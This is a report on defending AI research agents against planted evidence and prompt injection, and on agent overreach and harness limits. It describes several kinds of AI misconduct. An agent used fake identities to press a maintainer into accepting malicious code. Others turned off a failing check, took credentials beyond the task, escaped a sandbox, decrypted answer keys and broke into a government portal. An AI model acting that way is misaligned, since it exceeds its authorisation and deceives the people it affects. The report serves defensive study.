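Apparent confirmation made the false evidence harder to recognise, although it did not mislead every model more often. A second model graded each run from 0 to 2 on whether the agent had identified the evidence as unverifiable or falsely independent. The average across the ten agents fell from 1.02 for bare assertions to 0.33 for apparently confirmed ones. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap.

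Claude Opus 4.8 rarely follows hidden instructions in injection tests, but in this test it recommended invented brands in about a third to a half of the runs that exposed it to them. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model's resistance to hidden instructions is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance to false evidence.

People and agents usually catch mistakes by comparing sources, but this only works if the sources are independent. *EcoGEO* (2026) describes a set of linked pages, written in the styles of different kinds of source, that all describe a product's name, features and limitations consistently. An agent that compares these pages will find that they agree, because one person wrote them all.

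### Changing the criterion instead of praising the product

Luo and colleagues tested a subtler manipulation, which they call agenda seeding. The attacker invents a criterion for judging products, presents it as important and supplies measurements on which the favoured product does well. No page claims that the product is the best overall.

The experiment used an offline sandbox with 20 product categories, such as portable power stations and robot vacuums, each containing five invented products. The researchers set every product's scores on four ordinary buying criteria. One product led on three of the four and was the correct recommendation. The attacker's product ranked third. A language model wrote 18 honest pages per category from these scores, including reviews, forum threads and buying guides. In a sparse version, the category under test had only six pages, to imitate a subject that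 few people write about.

The agent searched in three rounds, took notes on each source and chose new queries based on what it had read. It then wrote a report of 300 to 500 words with citations, a ranking and a top pick. Without an attack, all three models tested chose the correct product in every run.

Each attack used three pages on three new sites, and none depended on knowing the agent's queries:

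- Plain promotion used an expert review, a comparison and a forum thread, all of which called the attacker's product the best.
- Promotion with injection used the same pages, with a sentence added to each that asked AI assistants to make the product their top pick.
- Agenda seeding used a buying guide that agreed with the honest pages but added a passage about the invented criterion. A laboratory report and a technical explainer then gave results on which the attacker's product led by a wide margin. The guide never mentioned that product.

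The whole study comprised 3,520 runs, including those with defences. Without defences, the attacker's product became the top pick in these shares of reports, with 100 runs behind each figure:

| Attack | 18 honest pages | 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Plain promotion | 0% | 6% |
| Promotion with injection | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

Under agenda seeding, the share of reports that recommended the correct product fell from 100 per cent to 80 and 64 per cent. The differences between agenda seeding and plain promotion are far too large to be due to chance. The other two attacks had small successes, which were mostly not statistically distinguishable from no attack.

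Plain promotion failed even though the agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in almost every report. Honest pages outnumbered the promotional ones and contradicted their claim about which product was best, and the agents sided with the majority. No honest page mentioned the invented criterion, so the only evidence on it came from the attacker's pages, which agreed with one another.

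The way a research agent plans also helped the attacker. In one run on portable power stations, Kimi-K3 read the guide and the explainer in its first round, which both mentioned an invented "Transient Load Stability Index". It searched for the index in the second round and found the laboratory report. Its final report ranked the attacker's product first, although the product led on none of the four ordinary criteria. Looking up an unfamiliar measure is sensible, and a person might well have done the same.

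The agents searched for the invented criterion in 72 per cent of runs with the full set of honest pages and 88 per cent with the sparse set. These follow-up searches were not essential, because in 82 per cent of runs with the sparse set the agents found the measurements in the first round, through general queries about the product. When the researchers removed the guide and left only the two pages about the criterion, the attack still worked on Qwen and DeepSeek, but its success rate fell from 12.5 to 10.0 per cent with the full set and from 27.5 to 18.8 per cent with the sparse set. The attack works mainly by getting the criterion into the evidence, and the guide and the follow-up searches make that more likely.

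The three models differed widely in how often they chose the attacker's product. Qwen3.8-Flash chose it in 22.5 per cent of runs with the full set and 47.5 per cent with the sparse set, Kimi-K3 in 30 per cent with each, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in only 2.5 and 7.5 per cent. DeepSeek's reports all mentioned the criterion, but it seldom decided the ranking. All three models had resisted plain promotion about equally well, so discounting advertising seems to be a separate ability from judging whether a criterion deserves any weight.

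Luo and colleagues claim to show that the attack is feasible, not to estimate its success against commercial products. Their search engine was a simple keyword ranker, and the real web has far more than 18 pages on most products. They also switched off the models' reasoning mode. In HAE-GEO, Bi and colleagues found that switching it on lowered the fooled rates of two models by 9 to 20 percentage points, so it may have a similar effect here.

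### Four defences against agenda seeding

Luo and colleagues then tried four defences, using Qwen and DeepSeek with both sets of pages. Each percentage in the table comes from 160 runs.

| Defence | Attacker's product chosen under attack | Correct choice under attack | Correct choice in clean runs | Tokens per clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 10,400 |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 17,600 |
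| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 10,300 |
| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% | 10,500 |

Injection detection uses a second model to read each new page and discard any that contains commands to an AI. It removed every page with a hidden instruction and kept every legitimate page. It did nothing against agenda seeding, because those pages contained no commands. It also increased the tokens used in a clean run by about 69 per cent.

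Query anchoring discards follow-up searches that stray too far from the original question. The researchers measured distance by comparing embeddings, and set the limit so that about nine in ten ordinary follow-up searches would pass. The limit blocked only 39 per cent of searches for the invented criterion, because a search about a power station's load stability is still close to the original topic of power stations. A stricter limit would also have blocked much of the ordinary research. Fixing the whole plan before the agent reads anything would prevent more of these searches, but the agent could not then follow up on what it learned.

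The verification prompt told the agent to compare sources, to be suspicious of criteria found in only a few, and to base its conclusions on claims that several independent sources supported. It reduced the attack's success rate from 20.0 to 8.8 per cent, and from 30 per cent to zero in a separate set of 20 runs with Kimi-K3. It prevented wrong answers largely by making the agent more likely to make no recommendation. In clean runs, correct recommendations fell from 100 to 86.2 per cent, mostly because the agent recommended nothing. Under attack, 22.5 per cent of reports made no top pick, and correct recommendations fell from 73.1 to 66.2 per cent.

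Whether that is a good trade depends on how the report is used. An analyst who gets no recommendation can ask again or read the sources. A firm that feeds reports straight into purchasing might prefer an agent that abstains to one that makes a confident mistake, but it would have to accept that the agent will sometimes abstain when there is a clear answer.

Cautionary prompts also had mixed results elsewhere. Dong and colleagues found that a simple reminder about unreliable websites was largely ineffective. In HAE-GEO, a cautious prompt cut the rate at which Kimi-K3 was fooled on the apparently confirmed pages from 35.9 to 18.8 per cent, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell only from 46.8 to 42.9 per cent. With the prompt, agents obtained independent evidence about the invented brand in about 17 per cent of exposed runs, up from about 2 per cent.

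Agents rarely rechecked a brand they had already accepted. With the cautious prompt, Bi and colleagues found only 23 runs in which an agent accepted an invented brand and later obtained independent evidence about it. The agent dropped the brand in 17 of them. This small sample suggests that checking usually leads to correction, although Bi and colleagues describe that step as a bottleneck. The larger difficulty seems to be getting agents to question a brand after they have accepted it.

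Luo and colleagues devised provenance tagging, which tracks where a line of research came from. If the agent searches for a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the software labels the pages found through that search as descending from a single source. The agent may read these pages but should not let a criterion that rests only on them decide the conclusion. Pages found by searching for a site's own concept will mention that concept, so they don't independently confirm that it matters.

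Tagging did not harm clean runs, and it lowered the attack's success rate from 20.0 to 15.0 per cent. It acted in only 21.2 per cent of attacked runs, because the agent had often seen the criterion on two of the attacker's sites before searching for it. An attacker can defeat a defence that counts sites by adding another site. When a second guide on another site replaced the explainer, tagging made almost no difference, and the attack succeeded in 18.8 per cent of runs without it and 17.5 per cent with it.

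Such a rule could also suppress true information. One laboratory might be the first to report a dangerous freezer fault, and every other page about it might rely on that report. The agent should mention the fault and say that the information originated with one laboratory, even if the rule keeps that information from changing the ranking.

### Restricting which sources an agent may use

A source allowlist lets the agent read only named websites. For the freezer comparison, it might contain the sites of the manufacturers, a standards body and a few established test laboratories. This would exclude the reseller's new review site, and would also have excluded all three of the attacker's pages in the agenda-seeding experiment, because they were on new domains.

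Restricting sources reduces coverage. Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, a blocklist of eight sites with user-written content, on Co-STORM. The blocklist stopped their attack, but the average number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the agent did not search for replacements. They conclude that blocking degrades reports, although an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score reflects how well the model writes more than what its sources contribute. For example, if owners' complaints are the only evidence that a certain compressor fails after three years, a report that omits them could get the same score but be much less useful to a buyer.

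Restricting sources also affects which publishers an agent reads. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, warns that a strict filter on promotional content may penalise small publishers that honestly describe their own products. A loose filter favours whoever can publish the most. In the analyst's case, a list limited to well-known laboratories might exclude the one small specialist that has tested all three freezers.

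An allowlist doesn't protect against edits to the sites it permits. It relies on a publisher's identity as a sign that the content is sound, but someone who edits a trusted page publishes under that identity, as Luo and colleagues point out. Zhang and colleagues cite an editor who wrote hundreds of false articles on Russian history for Chinese Wikipedia, which went unnoticed for more than a decade before coming to light in 2022. It would be safer to let the agent read sites that anyone can edit, but not use them as the only support for an important claim.

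Software can also judge pages individually, with limited success. One common filter looks for text that a language model rates as improbable, because some older attacks used garbled strings of words. The planted text in WARP was more fluent than genuine forum posts, so such a filter would have tended to remove the genuine posts and keep the planted ones. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to screen search results and roughly halved the attacks' success, although it caught only 44.2 per cent of the unreliable pages. The same model was easily misled when answering questions, but it can evidently recognise some bad sources when that is its only task, which is a reason to make screening a separate step. Zhang and colleagues estimate that screening every page would add 33 to 61 per cent to the number of model calls in their three agents, while screening only user-written pages would add 7 to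 11 per cent.

### What a citation check can establish

A citation check compares a claim in the report with the page cited for it. It can catch a reference that doesn't exist, a figure the agent copied wrongly, or a sentence that claims more than its source supports. If the checker also compares the source with the exact question, it may catch true but distracting evidence, such as energy figures for the wrong size of freezer. *Lazy Grounding* proposes a check of this kind for future agents.

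A planted page passes a citation check because it supports the claim. If the reseller's laboratory report gives its freezer the best score on an invented index, and the summary repeats that score with a link, the citation is correct. The check shows only that the agent reported its source faithfully. Verifying that the laboratory exists requires evidence from outside the page.

Luo and colleagues call this citation laundering because the footnote makes the planted claim seem credible. In the sparse version of their experiment, every report produced under agenda seeding cited at least one of the attacker's pages. A reader who clicked the link would have found what the report described.

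A website can recognise an agent's requests and serve it a different page from the one it shows to people, which is called cloaking. Someone who opens the citation then sees an innocent page and may assume that the agent made a mistake. None of the 34 coded studies examined cloaking against research agents. Luo and colleagues suggest fetching cited pages again from an independent connection and comparing the results. The harness could also keep a copy of each page as the agent received it.

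### What a person can test in the finished report

A person who reviews the report before anyone acts on it can't judge it by whether it sounds right. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. These pairs were more alike than clean reports on different questions within the same topic, because the attack had changed only a sentence or two. Checking every cited page is rarely practical either. Gemini Deep Research cited about 29 pages per question in their sample.

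The reviewer can start with the few claims that decide the recommendation and check how many independent sources support each one. Three pages that repeat one laboratory's result count as one source, even on different sites. Identical figures, links between the pages and publication within the same few days all suggest a common source. Luo and colleagues likewise propose that connections between publishers, page histories and dates of first appearance are better evidence of whether sources are independent than the number of sites. Software could gather most of this information and show it beside the claim.

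A claim having only one origin doesn't prove manipulation. A freezer's energy figure, for example, often comes only from the manufacturer's data sheet and may be accurate. But the reviewer then knows who the claim depends on and what that party stands to gain.

The comparison criteria need a separate check, because agenda seeding can succeed even when every statement about the ordinary criteria is true. The reviewer can list the criteria that influenced the ranking and mark the ones the user asked for. For each of the others, the run's record should show which page introduced it. The reviewer can then remove that criterion and see whether the recommendation changes. In the power station run, this would have exposed the problem without further research, since the winning product led on none of the four ordinary criteria.

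The analyst can make this easier by naming price, energy use, temperature stability and warranty in the original request and asking the agent to report any other criterion separately. The experiments described here measured what agents concluded, not what people noticed, so they did not test this approach or the reviewer's checks. Luo and colleagues list how people read and trust long reports as an open problem.

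Some new criteria will deserve attention. If the summary puts a freezer first because of an unfamiliar "door recovery index", the analyst can ask the other two suppliers for their figures and ask a standards body whether it recognises the measure. If none of them has heard of it, the analyst can ask the winning supplier who invented the index and rank the freezers without it.

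## Actions the user did not ask for

An agent can do harm even when none of the pages it reads is meant to mislead it. Suppose the folder of freezer quotes contains offers from only two of the three suppliers. The analyst asked for a comparison of three, so the agent finds the third supplier's sales address and uses send_email to ask for a price. To encourage a good offer, it includes the other two suppliers' confidential quotes, disclosing them to a competitor.

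Overreach is an action by the agent beyond what the user asked for or authorised. It often begins when the agent meets an obstacle, such as a missing file, a failed login or a refused request, and looks for another way to reach the goal using whatever permissions it has. The analyst provided send_email so that the agent could send one message to one colleague, but the agent can use it to email any address unless the harness restricts the recipient.

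An action can serve the user's goal without the user having authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a software reviewer that treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. By that standard, the email to the third supplier is overreach, even though it would have helped complete the comparison.

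### Three causes

Sometimes the agent makes what Anthropic calls an honest mistake, misreading the instruction or misjudging what an action will affect. It may send a summary to the wrong colleague when two are called Kim, or delete a shared file it mistakes for a temporary copy.

In other cases the agent understands the request but takes too much initiative, as with the email to the supplier. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and considers it hard to catch, because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving.

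A third cause is that the harness doesn't enforce a limit the user has stated. If the analyst writes "don't contact the suppliers" but the harness has no matching rule, the harness will still send the email when the model ignores the instruction. Misreading and excessive initiative lead a model to propose such an action, and the missing rule lets it go ahead. Often nobody has even stated the limit, because nobody expected the agent to need it.

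Better models don't necessarily solve this. Anthropic has found that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around unwritten restrictions. Claude models have escaped a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) to finish a task. They have also searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test and, in another case, worked out which benchmark they were taking and decrypted its answer key.

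### Incidents inside Anthropic

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents. In past incidents, Claude deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to excessive initiative, although the first also involved a misread instruction.

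The first four examples below are adapted from that log. The last two are attempts that Anthropic's software reviewer stopped before they ran.

| Request or obstacle | What Claude did or tried to do | A limit that could have contained it |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Tried to delete branches from the shared server | Permission to delete only the user's local copies |
| "Cancel my job" | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | Permission to delete only jobs the user started |
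| A login failed | Searched settings files for other credentials | Access only to the credentials for this task |
| A check failed before a release | Tried again with the check switched off | A check that the agent can't switch off |
| An upload to an internal drive failed | Tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site | Network access to internal addresses only |
| A request for read-only access to billing data | Chose a role with full administrative control | A ceiling on the rights the agent can grant |

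The failed upload is the closest to a research agent's work. Claude had a finished report to deliver, and a public site would have worked as well as the internal drive except that it wasn't confidential. The reviewer refused the upload to the public site and asked the user what to do next, so the report did not become public. In another case, the reviewer stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

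These cases show the variety of overreach better than its frequency. They come from coding and infrastructure work, and Anthropic published the prevented incidents when it announced the reviewer as the default. Anthropic also examined customers' coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It reports that 2.4 to 6.3 per cent of them, depending on how the session handled approvals, contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model graded the sessions, and the share among ordinary sessions is probably much lower because these had all been flagged.

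### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported the most serious documented overreach by agents under test. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes tests of seven models on two simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

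In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions in the first row were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The row therefore doesn't mean that Mythos 5 has a one-in-five chance of overreaching.

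In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considers this its clearest example of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically instructed to.

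AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the intended scope, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

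The sandbox protected AISI's own internal systems, and none of the agents broke out of it, but there was no equivalent barrier between the agents and everyone else on the internet. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on the vigilance of people outside the institute.

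The rate of 10 runs in 122 is a poor guide to how ordinary research agents behave. AISI gave the agents a hacking task, removed filters that customers can't remove, and tested models that aren't commercially available in that form. It doesn't yet know how far the agent understood that its targets were real, and it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. However, some of the test conditions are also common in ordinary research. Agents usually have access to the open web, users sometimes ask for things that can't be found, and hardly anyone lists every action the agent should avoid.

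### The Medicare portal

About five weeks before AISI's tests, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public medical spending broke into an Australian government website. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the events through emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

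The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia with spending figures for the country's public health insurance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister gave the date as 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

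The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia in an email that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It added that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no current evidence of access to personal information, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

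OpenAI didn't notice the breach for almost two months. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

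Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that by September, OpenAI's agents were known to have entered at least four Australian government sites, including the Medicare portal. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

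There is still no full independent account of the breach, so the public description of what the agent did on the server comes largely from OpenAI. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Although several headlines announced mandatory incident reporting, the review recommended only that the government "consider" it.

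### Limiting what the agent can reach and do

Filtering sources would not have prevented these incidents. In the Medicare case, the agent ran into a real obstacle at one agency and went to another. In Anthropic's case, a failed upload to an internal drive triggered the agent's action. Neither involved a hidden instruction or false claim that a filter could have removed, and an agent needs to know when a request has failed. The same is true of the freezer run, where the trigger is a quote that isn't in the folder.

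Anthropic points out that limits on what an agent can reach work whether an unwanted action comes from an attacker, a careless user or an inventive model. AISI similarly concluded from its tests that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries, so it is adding finer network controls and will require a reason for each grant of internet access.

A list of permitted websites might not have been enough for the Medicare portal, because the portal is a public source of official spending figures and a careful administrator could well have listed it for this assignment. Limits also have to cover what the agent may do at a permitted site, for example by letting it read published pages and tables but not send other kinds of request.

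Where a fixed limit would block too much legitimate work, a human or software reviewer can still detect that the analyst never named the third supplier as a recipient. Deciding what the user authorised is harder when the request was vague. Anthropic's software reviewer let through 17 per cent of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. One user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change did not authorise Claude to overwrite the project's shared history.

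The analyst can make overreach less likely by telling the agent what to do when something is missing, such as leaving the price blank and saying so. The agent then has an acceptable way to finish the task. If it still tries to email the supplier, a harness that permits only the colleague's address will block the message, and the analyst can ask for the third quote in person.

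## Tool allowlists, scoped credentials and network limits

A rule that limits send_email to one recipient works regardless of why the model proposed a different one, because the harness only compares two addresses. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) built a harness around such rules in *Agentao*, but they don't claim it guarantees safety, since the outcome still depends on sound tools and carefully written rules.

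Tool allowlists, scoped credentials and network limits can restrict which tools are available for a task, which arguments each tool accepts, which credential it uses and where it may send data.

### Default refusal and least privilege

An allowlist lists what the agent may use, and the harness refuses everything else. A blocklist lists what the agent may not use, and the harness permits the rest. Suppose an administrator later connects a file-sharing service to the firm's agents. With an allowlist of four tools, the freezer agent can't use the new share_file tool until someone adds it to the list, whereas with a blocklist it can use the tool until someone notices the risk and blocks it.

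Default refusal should also apply when the program that reads the rules crashes or takes too long, so the harness should hold the call. Jin and colleagues list this behaviour, called failing closed, among the protections against irreversible actions.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the rights it needs for its current task. The agent needs send_email if the analyst asks it to email a summary, but if the analyst only asks what the quotes contain, the tool just adds a way for data to leak. A permanent policy that covers both requests has to allow sending email, so least privilege requires a separate policy for each task.

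### A policy for the freezer comparison

The freezer run needs four tools. In the table, "ask" means that the harness holds the call until the analyst decides.

| Tool | Permitted arguments | Credential | Destination | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | Up to 200 characters, with no price from the folder | The firm's search key, which only the harness holds | One search company | Allow |
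| fetch | Addresses that the analyst typed or a search returned, for reading only | None, and no logged-in sessions | The public web, with each redirect checked as a new address | Allow |
| read_file | Files in the folder of quotes | A read-only token for that folder, which expires with the run | The firm's file server | Allow |
| send_email | One plain-text message to the named colleague, without images or attachments | A token that can send mail but not read the inbox | The firm's mail server | Ask |
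| Anything else | – | – | – | Deny |

The harness also denies any call to the four tools that doesn't fit its row. Each row stops some harmful calls and misses others:

| Tool | A harmful call that the row stops | A harmful call that the row doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| search | A query that combines a supplier's name with its quoted price | A query that describes the same price as "a third below list" |
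| fetch | A request to a reseller's server with the quoted prices written into the address | A request for a planted review, which the search returned, with false energy figures |
| read_file | Opening the payroll folder | Opening a quote that contains a hidden instruction |
| send_email | Sending the other suppliers' quotes to the third supplier | Sending the colleague a recommendation for the wrong freezer, if the analyst approves it |

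The calls the harness misses all have permitted arguments, and the harm comes from what the text means or what the agent does with it afterwards. The harness can detect a price written in digits, but not every hint at it. The misses can also combine. For example, a hidden instruction in one supplier's quote could lead the agent to search for hints about the other suppliers' prices.

### Rules on arguments

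*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a system for writing and checking rules of this kind. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a fixed value, a numerical limit or a text pattern. For the freezer run, one rule would allow send_email when the recipient is the colleague's address.

When the agent proposes a call, the checker tries that tool's forbidding rules before its allowing rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides whether the call is allowed. If none holds, the checker blocks the call. By default it then tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else, but a rule can instead end the run or refer the call to the user.

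Writing a new policy by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts it from the user's request before the agent has read anything untrusted. The draft may need to change during the run. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must read other messages and post a summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy has to become broader. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can be narrowed to allow only posts addressed to that name. One of the other messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and following it would require broadening the policy again.

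Progent automatically applies policy changes that narrow the set of permitted tool calls and requires approval for changes that expand it. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P) and an expansion when it allows any call that P does not. Because the rules are logical formulas, an SMT solver (a program that determines whether such formulas can be true together) can distinguish the two without a language model. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The stranger's message might lead the model to propose a wider policy, but that policy would not take effect without approval.

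Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office assistants handling banking, Slack, travel, email and calendars. They used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies.

| Arrangement on AgentDojo | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Policy drafted from the request and never changed | 2.5% |
| Policy updated during the run, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
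| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

The main result, 1.0 per cent, comes from runs in which Progent approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so monotonic confinement contributed nothing to it. The result shows that a language model can draft policies that fit the task closely, which is useful but not a guarantee. Denying every expansion stopped more attacks but also refused legitimate expansions, such as the one for the Slack post.

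Only 6 per cent of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would have had few to review. A long research run may need many more updates than a short office task. With 100 updates and the same share of expansions, the user would have six to review.

The experiments also show why limiting which tools an agent has is not enough. In one rival defence, a model picks the necessary tools before the run and removes the rest. This defence let through more attacks than Progent and completed fewer tasks, because it could only allow or block each tool entirely. For the freezer run, it would have to keep send_email, so the agent could email anyone.

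*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The check for expansions prevents this only if someone refuses the bad ones. A policy can also be wrong from the start. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools with names and descriptions very similar to legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person without prior knowledge could have told them apart. Handwritten rules based on such knowledge reduced the attack success rate to zero.

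This work has two limitations when applied to research agents. On AgentDojo, the policy always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools. A developer who copied that setting and counted search and fetch as read-only would always allow the two tools that can send quoted prices out of the firm. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permitted calls, such as persuading an agent to prefer one product, and attacks that affect only what the agent writes. For an agent that searches and reports, these may be the most common kinds of harm.

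### Credentials outside the agent's reach

A credential is the password, key or token that makes a service accept a request. Letting the agent use the analyst's own login is simplest, but it gives the agent access to payroll as well as the quotes. The token in the freezer policy is a scoped permission that only lets the agent read one folder until the run ends.

The harness can attach the token after checking the call, so the agent doesn't have to see it. Hidden instructions in a page then can't make the agent reveal the token.

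Anthropic uses this approach in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and network connection. The user's credentials stay in the real computer's key store. The virtual machine receives a token with reduced rights for one session, and the token can be revoked without affecting the user's login. Cowork can also limit access to a folder to reading only, reading and writing, or reading and writing without deletion. The harness has to resolve shortcuts before it checks a file's location, because a shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it.

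Anthropic concludes that only a limit on the agent's access could have stopped the theft of cloud credentials in its internal exercise. A network rule could have blocked the upload, or a file boundary could have kept the agent from accessing the credentials.

The harness must also avoid sending credentials to the wrong service. Docker's fetch tool can attach credentials to web requests, and its documentation, *Fetch Tool*, advises operators to name the exact hosts that should receive them. If a site redirects a request to a different host, the tool removes the credentials before following the redirect.

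Scoped credentials don't protect secrets that people have written into ordinary documents. In Rehberger's test of ChatGPT's deep research, the leaked credentials were in the text of project tickets, and a read-only token for the tracker would still have let the agent read them. A narrow token also doesn't prevent misuse within its scope. The freezer token gives access to every quote, which is all the information a competitor would want, so the policy also has to limit where the agent can send the contents.

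### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing data

Rules on arguments work well for a tool with a few simple fields but badly for a tool that runs code, because a harness can't determine everything a program will do from its text. A sandbox instead sets limits at the operating system level that apply to any program inside it.

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code after users had become less attentive to its many permission prompts. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write within the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84 per cent, which shows that most of the earlier ones were for actions that could be allowed automatically within a fixed boundary. The figure is for a coding agent and measures interruptions, not harm.

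A research agent can get part of the same benefit. Code that turns energy figures into a chart needs no network and can run in a closed sandbox. Search and fetch tools must contact other computers, so the harness needs egress control for them.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared egress control with instructions to the model. They gave an agent a web page with hidden instructions to send out a secret key from the agent's context, and tested each defence 30 times. Without a defence, the key leaked in every run. A firm instruction to treat web content as data reduced this to 66.7 per cent of runs. Labels around the page's text made no difference on their own, and with the instruction and labels together the key leaked in 56.7 per cent of runs. With an allowlist of four domains, the agent tried to send the key in every run and the harness blocked it every time.

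The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old, so a current model would probably follow the hidden instructions less often. The allowlist's success didn't depend on the model, but it did depend on an easy test, in which the attacker's server was clearly outside the list and three of the four permitted domains belonged to the fictional company. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could send data through a legitimate site they have taken over, or through one that redirects visitors elsewhere.

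Filters that inspected outgoing addresses for secrets also prevented every leak in this test. But a software key is easier to recognise than a freezer price, because the key is long, random and often labelled as a key, while the price looks like any other number.

Isolation makes agents harder for the firm's own security staff to monitor. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that the software they use to monitor programs on employees' computers couldn't track activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

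### A leak through an approved address

Cowork's network allowlist permitted traffic to Anthropic's own API because the product can't work without it. An outside party showed Anthropic how an attacker could exploit this entry. In the attack, a file planted in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file-storage service. The software enforcing the allowlist let the files through to the attacker's account because the destination was on the list.

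Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now regards each entry as granting capabilities, because allowing an address allows every function the agent can reach there. In this case, allowing the agent to contact Anthropic's service also allowed it to upload files to any customer's account.

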